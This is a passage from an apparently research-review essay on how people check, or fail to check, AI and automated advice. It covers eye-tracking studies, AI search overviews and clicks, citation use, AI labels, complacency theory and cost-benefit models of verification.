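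Physicians in another experiment rejected most of the unsafe advice without looking back at the case more than usual. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing a nurse. For each patient, the physicians first made their own assessment and chose doses of two treatments. They then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation and could change their doses. The recommendation was unsafe for two of the six patients.

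The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically. The 19 physicians with eye-tracking data made an average of 960 fixations on the AI screen when its advice was unsafe and 700 when it was safe. But they did not look significantly more at the explanations, or at the monitor and chart, when the advice was unsafe.

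More attention to the advice therefore went with better decisions in this experiment, but may not have caused them. The unsafe recommendations were for extremely high or low doses, so physicians could have recognized them as odd at once and then looked at them for longer. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), a companion paper on the same 19 physicians, Nagendran and colleagues found no clear correlation between how much physicians looked and how far they moved their doses toward the AI's. They caution that the sample was too small to rule out a difference in attention to the explanations.

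The physicians had already examined the patient and committed to a dose, so they could compare the advice with what they remembered. Counting only looks made after the advice appears leaves out that earlier examination. People who start with the AI's answer have no such memory to compare it with. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answering questions about short videos asked the AI and then checked the video in 7.9% of cases when the AI was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. Some evidently noticed that an answer was implausible, but checking remained uncommon.

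### Code with an AI label

When programmers review AI-written code, the AI's output is the case they have to inspect. A label identifying the code as AI-written could make them more careful or more trusting. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested the effect of such a label on 32 software practitioners, who each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the experimenters added faults and labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label, so differences in the code cannot explain the results.

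Reviewers looked at labeled passages for longer. For one six-line passage, fixation time rose by about 5 seconds from an average of 15. For a more complex 25-line passage, it rose by about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference for very short passages.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that the reviews took longer but were no more thorough, because the reviewers' eyes moved in jumps of about the same length. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Jump length is a narrow measure of thoroughness, since reading every line twice produces jumps of the same length as reading it once. The extra time may also have had little to do with beliefs about AI, because the experimenters highlighted the labeled passages, and the highlighting could have attracted attention whatever the label said.

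The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen reviewers said they used it. Some treated it as a specification and looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. This helps catch code that does the wrong job, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the prompt itself.

The experimenters did not score whether reviewers found the faults, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers who looked at faulty code for longer found more faults, but as in AutoCAMS, they may have looked longer because they had noticed the fault. They also describe a study by Tang and colleagues in which developers who knew that AI had written the code searched harder and looked back and forth between code and comments more often. According to *GazeCopilot* (2025), the developers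 who did not know were more likely to overlook flaws in the logic. *GazeCopilot* calls this automation bias, but developers who don't know that a machine wrote the code can hardly be deferring to the machine.

A label can also redirect attention. In another experiment that Khojah and colleagues describe, reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when the code was labelled as machine-written. One developer in the 2026 study pointed out that AI-written code may pass its tests and still be logically wrong, though tests are a reasonable place to look for errors.

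Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 studies of how people look at text, images and video made by AI. They found that people did not consistently look at this material more or less than at other material. In studies with other evidence about why people looked longer, longer looks more often reflected difficulty, uncertainty or checking than a preference for the material.

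### Did people who checked make fewer errors?

Most of these experiments cannot answer this question, because they did not include wrong advice or did not score what people did with it.

| Study | Attention to the case | Measure of error | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollwagen and colleagues | Share of fixation time on the shift plan | None, only the number of suggestions accepted | Not identified |
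| Oveisi and Manjunatha | Fixation time on the game | Points and victims rescued | Not deliberately included |
| Han and colleagues | Time on the X-ray, and eye movements between it and the advice | Wrong advice accepted | 6 of 24 cases |
| Festor and colleagues | Fixations on the chart, monitor and mannequin | Unsafe advice not stopped | 2 of 6 cases |
| Khojah and colleagues | Fixation time and length of eye movements on the code | None | Faults in the code, not scored |

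The chest X-ray experiment also logged whether people zoomed in on the image, inspected part of it or opened the card, which allows a rough comparison between cases with and without these steps. The published percentages imply that people without access to the card rejected wrong advice in about 60% of the cases where they took one of these steps and 47% of the cases where they did not. With access to the card, the figures were 67% and 50%.

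Checking was therefore associated with better decisions in both groups, but in a third or more of the logged checks, the person still accepted wrong advice. The log also does not include people who studied the X-ray without clicking. As in the prescribing experiment, people chose when to check, and they may have checked because they already doubted the advice.

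## Do AI-generated summaries replace reading the sources?

The clinicians who judged X-rays with AI advice had each X-ray in front of them, but someone who reads an AI summary usually hasn't seen the documents it summarizes. To check it, they have to leave the page, find the relevant passage in a longer text and compare the two, so consulting the raw data takes much more effort, in SEEV's sense, than glancing at a gauge. Many summaries link to their sources, which makes checking easier but can also give the impression that somebody has already checked.

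A summary may lead people to click on fewer links but check claims just as often, because many of the clicks they skip were never meant as checks. Even if people do check less, they may not form more false beliefs if the summary is accurate or the sources are no more accurate than it is.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, examined the summaries that Google puts above many search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, broke the overviews into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with the pages that the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% conflicted with the cited page, and the text that the researchers' software could retrieve from the page did not address another 7.0%.

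Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the searches. If the claims came from all of these overviews, each overview contained about 13 claims on average, including one or two without support. A reader who opened the citations would fail to find the claim there roughly 11% of the time. This is not an error rate, because an unsupported claim can still be true and a cited page can be wrong.

### Do people click less because of the summary?

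The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

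The Pew researchers could not see the pages people had seen, so they ran the same searches again in April and recorded whether a summary appeared. Some searches are probably in the wrong group as a result, but random mistakes would make the groups look more alike. A bigger problem is that Google does not show summaries at random. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches with one or two words. Someone who types the name of a store probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks when it closes may only want the time.

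Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed these records, adjusting for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. The odds of clicking on a result were still about half as high with a summary, though the difference was smaller for longer searches. The form of the search mattered more for whether people ended their session. With a summary, the estimated odds of ending it were roughly 60% higher for searches that were not questions, but only about 20% higher for questions. The adjustments do not account for how easily a sentence or two could answer a search, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim.

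Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by hiding overviews at random. Early in 2026, more than 1,000 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For another 396, it changed nothing. A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, but many dropped out. The extension also recorded when an overview would have appeared, so the table compares searches of the same kind.

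| | Clicks per search, normal page | Clicks per search, overviews hidden | No click, normal page | No click, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| Searches that do not | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks to other websites by 38%, and this drop cannot be due to easier questions. The two groups hardly differed on searches without an overview, so the extension probably had no other effect. Almost no participants noticed that anything was missing.

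It is less clear why people clicked less. They may have found what they needed in the overview, or the overview may have pushed the links down the page, where they would have got fewer clicks whatever was above them. Both explanations predict what was found: the effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page, and the highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. Showing people a box of the same size with nothing useful in it would help to separate the two explanations.

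A natural experiment also found a reduction. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the German and French versions of the same articles. Between May and December 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French ones. (Xu and colleagues cite a figure of about 15% from this research, but the October 2026 version gives these lower ones.)

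Comparing articles on the same subjects removes most differences in question difficulty, but it does not rule out other changes that affected only English readers. The effect on searches that showed an overview was probably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and many searches there did not show one.

AI answers do not always reduce reading. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a randomized experiment with 37,561 people who searched the archive of *The Washington Post*. Some saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five articles. The share of their searches that led to a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower, but clicks on articles cited in the AI answer offset 14 of those points. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the session. Readers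 with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall.

The *Post*'s readers may have used the citations more than Google's users because they had come to the site to read its articles. Google's design may also matter, since a phone may not show an overview's sources until the user taps "Show more". Lee and colleagues also report that readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information in total, but that figure includes every answer displayed, whether or not anyone read it.

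### What does a missing click mean?

A person who clicks on nothing may have given up, or may have found the answer on the results page. Search engineers call the second case good abandonment. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, developed a measure at Microsoft to tell successful searches from failed ones. For searches without a click, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.68, where guessing would give 0.50. A search counts as successful if the person seems to have got what they wanted, so the answer could still be wrong.

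The people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw overviews. In a later article with slightly updated figures, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked on a link stayed on the website for about as long in both groups, and were no more likely to leave it quickly. If overviews had mainly replaced quick visits to look up a single fact, and left the visits people made to check something, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. Visits were about as long in both groups, which suggests that overviews displaced some careful reading too, but the evidence is weak because time on a page is a crude measure of why someone went there.

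Click records also don't show checks that people make without leaving the results page. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, had 36 people carry out ten searches on simulated Google pages. People looked at the AI overview for an average of 27.3 seconds and at the ranked results below it for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. That is enough time to compare the overview with several of the short extracts under the links. One participant described using the results to "confirm or cross-check" the overview, and several others mentioned the need to check. But people may have spent this time just looking for a link to open.

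Every page in this experiment had an overview, so the experiment cannot show how much overviews reduce the time people spend looking at the results. Allawati and colleagues found that participants spent 9% of their viewing time on the first result, and compared this with 31% in earlier research where the page had only ranked results. The comparison is only suggestive because the pages and participants were different. The researchers had also removed the citation links from the overviews, so participants could check an overview only by using the ranked results.

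### Do citations take the place of checking?

Chatbot users seldom open the sources an answer cites. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of interaction with references, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were highly satisfied with most of the chatbots, and they often accepted answers without looking at the references, even when a chatbot's references were less accurate.

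People who ignore a chatbot's citations may still check its answers in other ways. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026, *The Decision to Verify*) asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, with links to its sources. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Excluding AI tools, only 1% of those pages were ones the chatbot had linked to. People who checked an answer mostly went elsewhere, and a button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. Counting only clicks on citations therefore underestimates how much people check.

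Neither study shows that people assume a cited answer has already been checked. Participants may have skipped the links because the answer seemed plausible, and they might have checked just as little without the links. To test this, researchers would have to show people the same answers with and without citations and record whether they looked for evidence elsewhere.

If readers are reassured by a citation they have not opened, they probably judge it by the name of the website, which tells them little about whether the page supports the claim. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the other websites on the first page of results, but a website's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim. Nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear among those results, so someone who only scanned the results would not see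 them.

### Do AI labels make readers more careful?

Labelling a text as written or edited by AI could have the opposite effect to a citation, because it gives readers a reason to doubt the text. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, programmers reviewing code looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, found a similar effect with news articles, but only for short labels. Their 34 participants each read four articles without a label, then eight with either a one-line label or a longer explanation of how the newsroom had used AI.

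Readers had longer total fixation times and made more eye movements with the one-line label than with no label, particularly when the label said AI had helped edit the article. The longer explanation did not have this effect, although it added more words to read. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short label leaves readers with an unanswered question, so they examine the article more closely.

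The unlabeled articles always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Order alone does not explain why only the short label made a difference, but differences between the groups might, since each had only about 17 people. The researchers also excluded six people who said they had not noticed or read the label in at least one session, even though they had instructions to read it. Ordinary readers, who have no such instructions, would probably overlook the label more often.

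Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) put false labels on some health information to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. People trusted information less when it was labeled as coming from AI, but they trusted text that a language model had actually written more than text by health professionals. In a laboratory study with 40 people, eye movements also varied with the label and with the true source. This difference could reflect doubt, curiosity or difficulty understanding the text. Neither this study nor the one on news measured whether people went on to check another source, so a closer look at labeled text is not yet evidence of more verification.

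### Does less checking lead to more wrong answers?

The experiments on search traffic did not test what people came to believe, so they cannot show that the lost clicks led to mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies. Testing whether summaries mislead people would require questions with known answers.

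Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), in which people judged whether claims were true with the help of either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. Those with ChatGPT were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when its explanation was wrong. This is the usual pattern with automated aids, so average accuracy can hide the harm from wrong answers.

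The other experiment, by Kim and colleagues (2024), comes closest to connecting less checking with more errors. People who answered medical questions with AI reported checking other sources less and gave fewer correct answers overall than people without AI. Searching the web made AI users less likely to accept the AI's answer blindly and improved their accuracy. However, participants reported their own checks and, as in the prescribing experiment, decided when to check.

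In an experiment, Yazan and colleagues recorded people's page visits instead of asking about them. They gave each person six questions and made the chatbot's first answer wrong for three. People followed wrong answers even though they could check them. Whether someone checked depended more on their existing views, such as their general trust in chatbots, than on the answer. Some people always checked and others never did. A warm, friendly style also made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

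Consulting other AI tools predicted accuracy, but the number of ordinary websites visited did not. One likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues wrote questions that are hard to answer by searching, and chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. One question, for example, was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is not a single animal. Someone who searched could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the mistake.

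Searching less does not necessarily leave people with more false beliefs. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online to evaluate false news raised the probability that people would rate it as true by 18–22%.

Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished the survey in less than five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove people who made no effort, but it also removes some of those who relied on the chatbot most, so the experiment may underestimate how often people accept an answer without checking.

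People can also question the AI itself. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when ChatGPT was wrong, participants' final answers matched its answer in nine cases and differed in four. Asking follow-up questions did not improve accuracy overall, and participants changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases. But one participant noticed inconsistencies in ChatGPT's replies, asked about individual facts in three more rounds and reached the right answer. As in AutoCAMS, noticing a conflict seems to have prompted the closer check.

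### Students with ChatGPT, web search or both

In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) recorded eye movements, checks and scores in the same experiment. They gave 96 college students a problem about after-sales rules in online retail that included conflicting or incomplete information. A third could use ChatGPT, a third the Bing search engine without AI answers, and a third both. The students then solved a second, similar problem with the same tools. The researchers instructed all the students to check relevant claims.

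| | ChatGPT only | Web search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time on source details | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Students who tried to cross-check a claim | 25.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| Students who copied AI text directly | 43.8% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Time for both problems | 24.2 min | 29.1 min | 26.8 min |
| Average score, first problem | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Average score, second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

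Source details include links, dates and the names of authors and publishers, but not the main text of a web page. The first row therefore shows how much students looked at where information came from, not how much of the evidence they read.

Part of the gap in checking came from the experiment's design, because students with only ChatGPT could not open outside pages. Those who tried to cross-check did so by asking ChatGPT for a second source. The ChatGPT-only students did not score significantly lower on either problem than students with only web search.

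Comparing the other two groups is fairer, since both could open web pages. Students who had ChatGPT as well as web search spent a larger share of the time looking at source details than students who had only web search, cross-checked about as often, and scored higher on the second problem. Having an AI answer therefore did not stop them from consulting sources, at least when the task told them to check, which is an instruction people don't have when they search on their own.

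Across all three groups, students who looked more at source details and tried to cross-check scored higher on the second problem, even after Ma and colleagues adjusted for group. But the scores partly reflected the quality of the students' sources, so a student who consulted better sources could score higher without making fewer factual mistakes. The published totals do not separate source quality from factual accuracy.

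In the two groups with web access, students who compared at least two independent sources also scored higher. Once the researchers controlled for this, the number of sources students clicked on did not predict their scores. The studies of search traffic count only clicks, so they cannot distinguish people who compare sources from those who read a single page and accept it.

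## Is it a mistake to check a reliable aid less?

Checking sources takes time, and the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support most of the claims, so a reader who checked them all would mostly learn nothing new. Much the same is true of a controller who keeps scanning the radar while using an aid that rarely misses a conflict. Checking less may be neglect or a sensible use of limited time. The word "complacency" implies neglect, and researchers have argued since 2000 about whether the evidence justifies the term.

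### A missed failure does not prove complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued against the word "complacency" in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Operators usually have several things to watch and can look at only one at a time. They should look most often where they are most likely to find something that matters, so they should rarely check a system that almost never fails. But even an operator who monitors ideally will miss some failures, because they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the system fails.

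In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, students had 10 seconds to respond to a malfunction. Ignoring reaction time, someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch one malfunction in three, which is the rate for the students with the best alarm. Whether a glance every 30 seconds is too infrequent depends on what else the students had to do and how much each malfunction mattered, and the detection rate doesn't measure either.

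Moray restated the argument in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), which compares how often operators look with the best possible rate. Moray calls operators *complacent* if they look less often than that, *sceptical* if they look more often, and *eutactic*, or well calibrated, if they look about as often as is best. The terms describe how often operators look, not whether they catch failures, so a sceptical operator can still miss a failure through bad luck, and a complacent one can happen to look at the right moment.

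By this standard, the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh does not establish complacency. The group with constant reliability missed far more malfunctions than the group with alternating reliability. The first group may have been complacent, but it is equally possible that the second was sceptical.

Merritt and colleagues (2019) write in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that definitions of complacency generally require monitoring below some normative rate, yet studies often count an operator as complacent for missing an error or responding too slowly. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

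### When is a check worth its cost?

To call someone complacent, then, a researcher needs to know how much checking is worth. For a single decision, a simple rule gives the answer. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes one minute and reveals 80% of errors, the aid is wrong in 2% of cases, and following a wrong diagnosis wastes 30 minutes. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.48 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. The operator should skip it, and will then be wrong 2% of the time. The other rows in the table change one or two of these invented numbers.

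| Situation | p | d | L (minutes) | Average saving (minutes) | Worth one minute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable aid, modest loss | 2% | 80% | 30 | 0.48 | No |
| The aid is really wrong in 5% of cases | 5% | 80% | 30 | 1.20 | Yes |
| One error in 100 costs 6,000 minutes | 2% | 80% | 90 | 1.44 | Yes |
| Each error also costs other people 90 minutes | 2% | 80% | 120 | 1.92 | Yes |
| As above, but the operator reads inattentively | 2% | 40% | 120 | 0.96 | No |

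In the second row, an operator who still believes that the aid is wrong in only 2% of cases will skip a worthwhile check. In the third, 99 out of 100 errors lead to the usual loss of 30 minutes, so an operator could work for years without seeing the one error that justifies all the checks. In the fourth, an operator who counts only personal losses reasons correctly but makes the wrong choice for everyone else. The last row applies to the AutoCAMS students who opened every reading without taking in what it showed. Such a check takes nearly as long as a careful one and may not be worth making.

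Catching an error doesn't save the whole loss it would have caused, because someone still has to correct it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system and decides how deeply to verify the result. A worker who finds an error has to do the task by hand, so one who wouldn't suffer from the error has a reason not to look for it. Checking can also lead people to reject correct advice, and that risk should be counted among its drawbacks.

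### Learning how often the aid is wrong

The rule depends on the aid's true error rate, which operators can only estimate. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before its first wrong one. An aid that was wrong 15% of the time would still get its first 18 diagnoses right about once in 20 tries. So the run was decent evidence that the aid was good, but operators had only weak grounds for thinking it was good enough to leave unchecked.

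Those students checked most of the diagnoses, but people who check less may also learn less about the aid. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can do a task alone, accept an AI answer, or verify it, and who learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. When they accept an answer without verifying it, they get a noisier signal that tends to make the AI look better than it is. A check can therefore be worth more than the simple rule implies, because it also improves the estimate of *p* for later decisions. Someone who stops checking because *p* seems low no longer collects the evidence that could show it is higher.

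In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2018) treat this as a general problem in economics. They assume that people ignore information they consider unimportant under their theory of the world, and ask when a mistaken theory can persist. For example, an officer who is sure that the GPS can't fail has no reason to check the Loran-C reading, and so never sees the discrepancy.

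A short run of luck can have the same effect. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, England, in which a railway team walked back from work along a line where trains were running. They had done this earlier without incident and assumed it would be safe after lunch. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, suggests replacing "complacency" with two possibilities: the person did not perceive the risk, or perceived it and accepted it. In terms of the rule, the person has either misjudged *p* or *L* or decided that the check is not worth making.

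People seem to respond to the size of the loss. *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports five experiments with AI advice that was usually wrong. People sought the advice less and overrode it more when they earned money for accuracy. The payments only partly corrected their reliance on the advice, so low stakes do not explain all of it.

### How often to look at something that keeps running

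An operator who monitors a continuous process has to decide how often to check it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, analyzed this decision in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970). Information about a changing system becomes less valuable as it ages, but each new sample takes effort, so the best interval between checks balances the two.

A simplified version works for failures that last until someone notices them. Suppose an operator checks every *T* hours at a cost of *c* per check, the aid fails *f* times per hour, and each hour of unnoticed failure costs *k*. A failure lasts half an interval on average before the next check, so for rare failures the total cost per hour is

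c/T + f × k × T/2

The total is lowest when T = √(2c / fk). If a check takes one minute, an hour of unnoticed failure wastes 20 minutes, and the aid fails once in 1,000 hours, the operator should check every 10 hours. If the aid fails only once in 100,000 hours, the operator should check every 100 hours.

The aid in the second case is 100 times as reliable, which justifies checking it less, but the best rate of checking is still a tenth as high as in the first case. Even when the operator checks at that rate, the average failure goes unnoticed for 50 hours instead of 5. A failure that goes unnoticed for a long time therefore doesn't prove complacency any more than a missed failure does.

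The 33 hours that the *Royal Majesty* spent off course do not by themselves show that its officers checked too rarely. Their failure to check in the last hours of the voyage is harder to defend. Comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have taken very little effort, the ship was approaching shoals, and lookouts had reported lights that did not belong on the route. Each was a reason to check, and the lights were direct evidence that an error had become more likely.

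Drivers face a similar choice whenever they look away from the road. Jokinen et al. (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, argue that drivers weigh the probable consequences instead of following fixed rules. The paper cites Wierwille's 1993 model, in which drivers look away for about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at a time, depending on the traffic.

### Did the AutoCAMS students check too little?

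Parasuraman and Manzey responded to Moray and Inagaki's challenge in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They agreed that missed failures are not enough to show complacency and that researchers need a standard for monitoring. They used the list of readings needed to confirm each diagnosis in AutoCAMS as that standard. Students opened fewer readings than the list required, so they were complacent by this standard.

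This reply fixes half of the problem, because it measures checking directly instead of inferring it from errors. But the list contains the readings that an operator needs in order to be *certain*, and certainty may not be worth the effort of checking them all.

In the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid gave students 12 diagnoses, one of them wrong. The students could open a reading about every four seconds, so if confirming a diagnosis takes four readings, a full check takes about 16 seconds. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis wastes 60 seconds, so even a perfect check saves only 60/12 = 5 seconds on average. By this rough calculation, the students should not have checked at all if only time mattered.

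A wrong repair also leaves the fault in place while conditions in the cabin get worse. If that is as bad as losing 10 minutes, a perfect check saves 50 seconds and is well worth making. The AutoCAMS score does not include a figure for this harm, so it cannot show which of these calculations applies.

Even in the second calculation, a full check may be too much. What matters for each reading is how much it adds to the previous ones. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) states this condition for chains of AI agents that check what they receive. A higher level of checking pays if its extra cost is no more than the loss, times the chance that the input is wrong, times the gain in detection. (The formula also multiplies by the chance that the agent makes no new error of its own, because checking the input is wasted if the output will be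 wrong anyway.)

The table applies this to the 50 seconds at stake, with invented detection rates.

| Reading | Wrong diagnoses exposed so far | Time saved by this reading | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 35 s | 4 s |
| Second | 90% | 10 s | 4 s |
| Third | 97% | 3.5 s | 4 s |
| Fourth | 100% | 1.5 s | 4 s |

An ideal operator would stop after two readings and score 50%, lower than the students' average of 60%. A low score is therefore compatible with good judgment. This doesn't show that the students were right, because different detection rates would give a different answer.

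There is a better argument that some students checked too little. They kept opening readings between faults, although opening one or two more readings right after an alarm would probably have been more informative. The experimenters had also warned them to cross-check. Someone who disregards such a warning may be falling short of what the job requires, even if checking takes more effort than it is worth to them personally.

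Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had a higher penalty than the model's optimum. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with blaming complacency for the poor results.

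In their model, the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This conflicts with Moray's argument and with both rules above, in which reliability always matters. The choice of model therefore largely determines who counts as complacent. If the best strategy is fixed, an operator who checks a more reliable aid less often moves toward or away from it depending only on how often they checked before.

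### What if the aid is right and people still decide worse?

Economists have recently studied how AI advice changes the information people gather afterward. Many use *rational inattention*, a theory in which people choose how much to find out by weighing the benefit against the mental effort or other resources it takes. Under this theory, a person can check less without making a mistake in reasoning.

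*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a machine that provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information. The machine always improves the overall accuracy of decisions, although it can make certain errors, such as false positives, more common. It can also lead people to put in more effort, specifically when time pressure or multitasking limits them most. The model therefore shows that a heavy workload need not make it rational to think less. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency under this kind of multiple-task load, but the two results do not directly contradict each other, because the machine in the model never gives false information.

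Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show that advice can also make decisions worse on average. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be in one of three states:

- low-risk (30% of patients), where treatment has a value of 1
- unsuitable for treatment (60%), where it has a value of −3
- severely ill (10%), where it has a value of 3

Not treating always has a value of 0. Without AI, the doctor runs some tests and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average. Subtracting 0.244 for the tests leaves 0.120.

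Now the doctor has an AI system that detects severe illness with perfect accuracy. If the patient is severely ill, the doctor treats them. If not, the patient is twice as likely to be unsuitable as to be low-risk, and telling the two apart is no longer worth the cost of testing, so the doctor sends the patient home. Decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Their quality has fallen by 17.6%, but the doctor's net result has risen from 0.120 to 0.300 because there are no testing costs.

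The aid in this example makes no errors. Testing less harms low-risk patients who would have benefited from treatment and whom further tests might have identified. Whether the doctor has made a mistake depends on who bears the burden of testing. Testing less is an improvement if the 0.244 is a real cost to the hospital, but if it is only the doctor's effort, patients may reasonably want the doctor to keep testing.

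In Chen and colleagues' model, advice can't make decisions worse when there are only two possible states, because it then only makes one state seem more likely and the other less. With three states, advice can settle one question and remove the incentive to investigate another. They also prove that wherever such harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers the quality of decisions and then raises it.

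A trusted answer can also do harm because many people use it. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), readers can ignore an AI summary of research papers, trust it or verify it. If verifying takes more than a certain amount of effort, it is never the best choice, and everyone who uses the summary shares any error in it. Each reader may lose too little from the error to justify a check, even though one reader who checked and passed on the result could have protected them all.

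### How much does good advice reduce effort?

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argued that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI system improves, so a person working with a better system can get worse results. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some of them with algorithmic recommendations, and concluded that people are more likely to free-ride when the advice is very good, and that people and AI may perform best together when the AI is less accurate.

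A later experiment found a much weaker effect. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people online to judge whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the simple rule recommends if the AI's confidence is justified. But this hardly reduced the precision of the information they gathered themselves, and showing them the AI's full estimate was still better than hiding part of it.

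People's larger mistake was relying on the AI too little. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and let people decide the rest.

The participants were untrained people checking general facts, whereas a controller with a radar screen has much better evidence for checking an aid. Even so, the remaining value of human judgment in fact-checking was shrinking. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, the best division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

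## Do people err because they looked less, or do both have another cause?

Checking a reliable aid less often can cause errors when the aid fails, even if it is a sensible choice. But if people who carelessly skip a check would have made the same mistake after looking, skipping it didn't cause the error. In most studies of aids, researchers can't easily tell which happened, because they record how much people check but don't control it.

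### Four explanations for the same records

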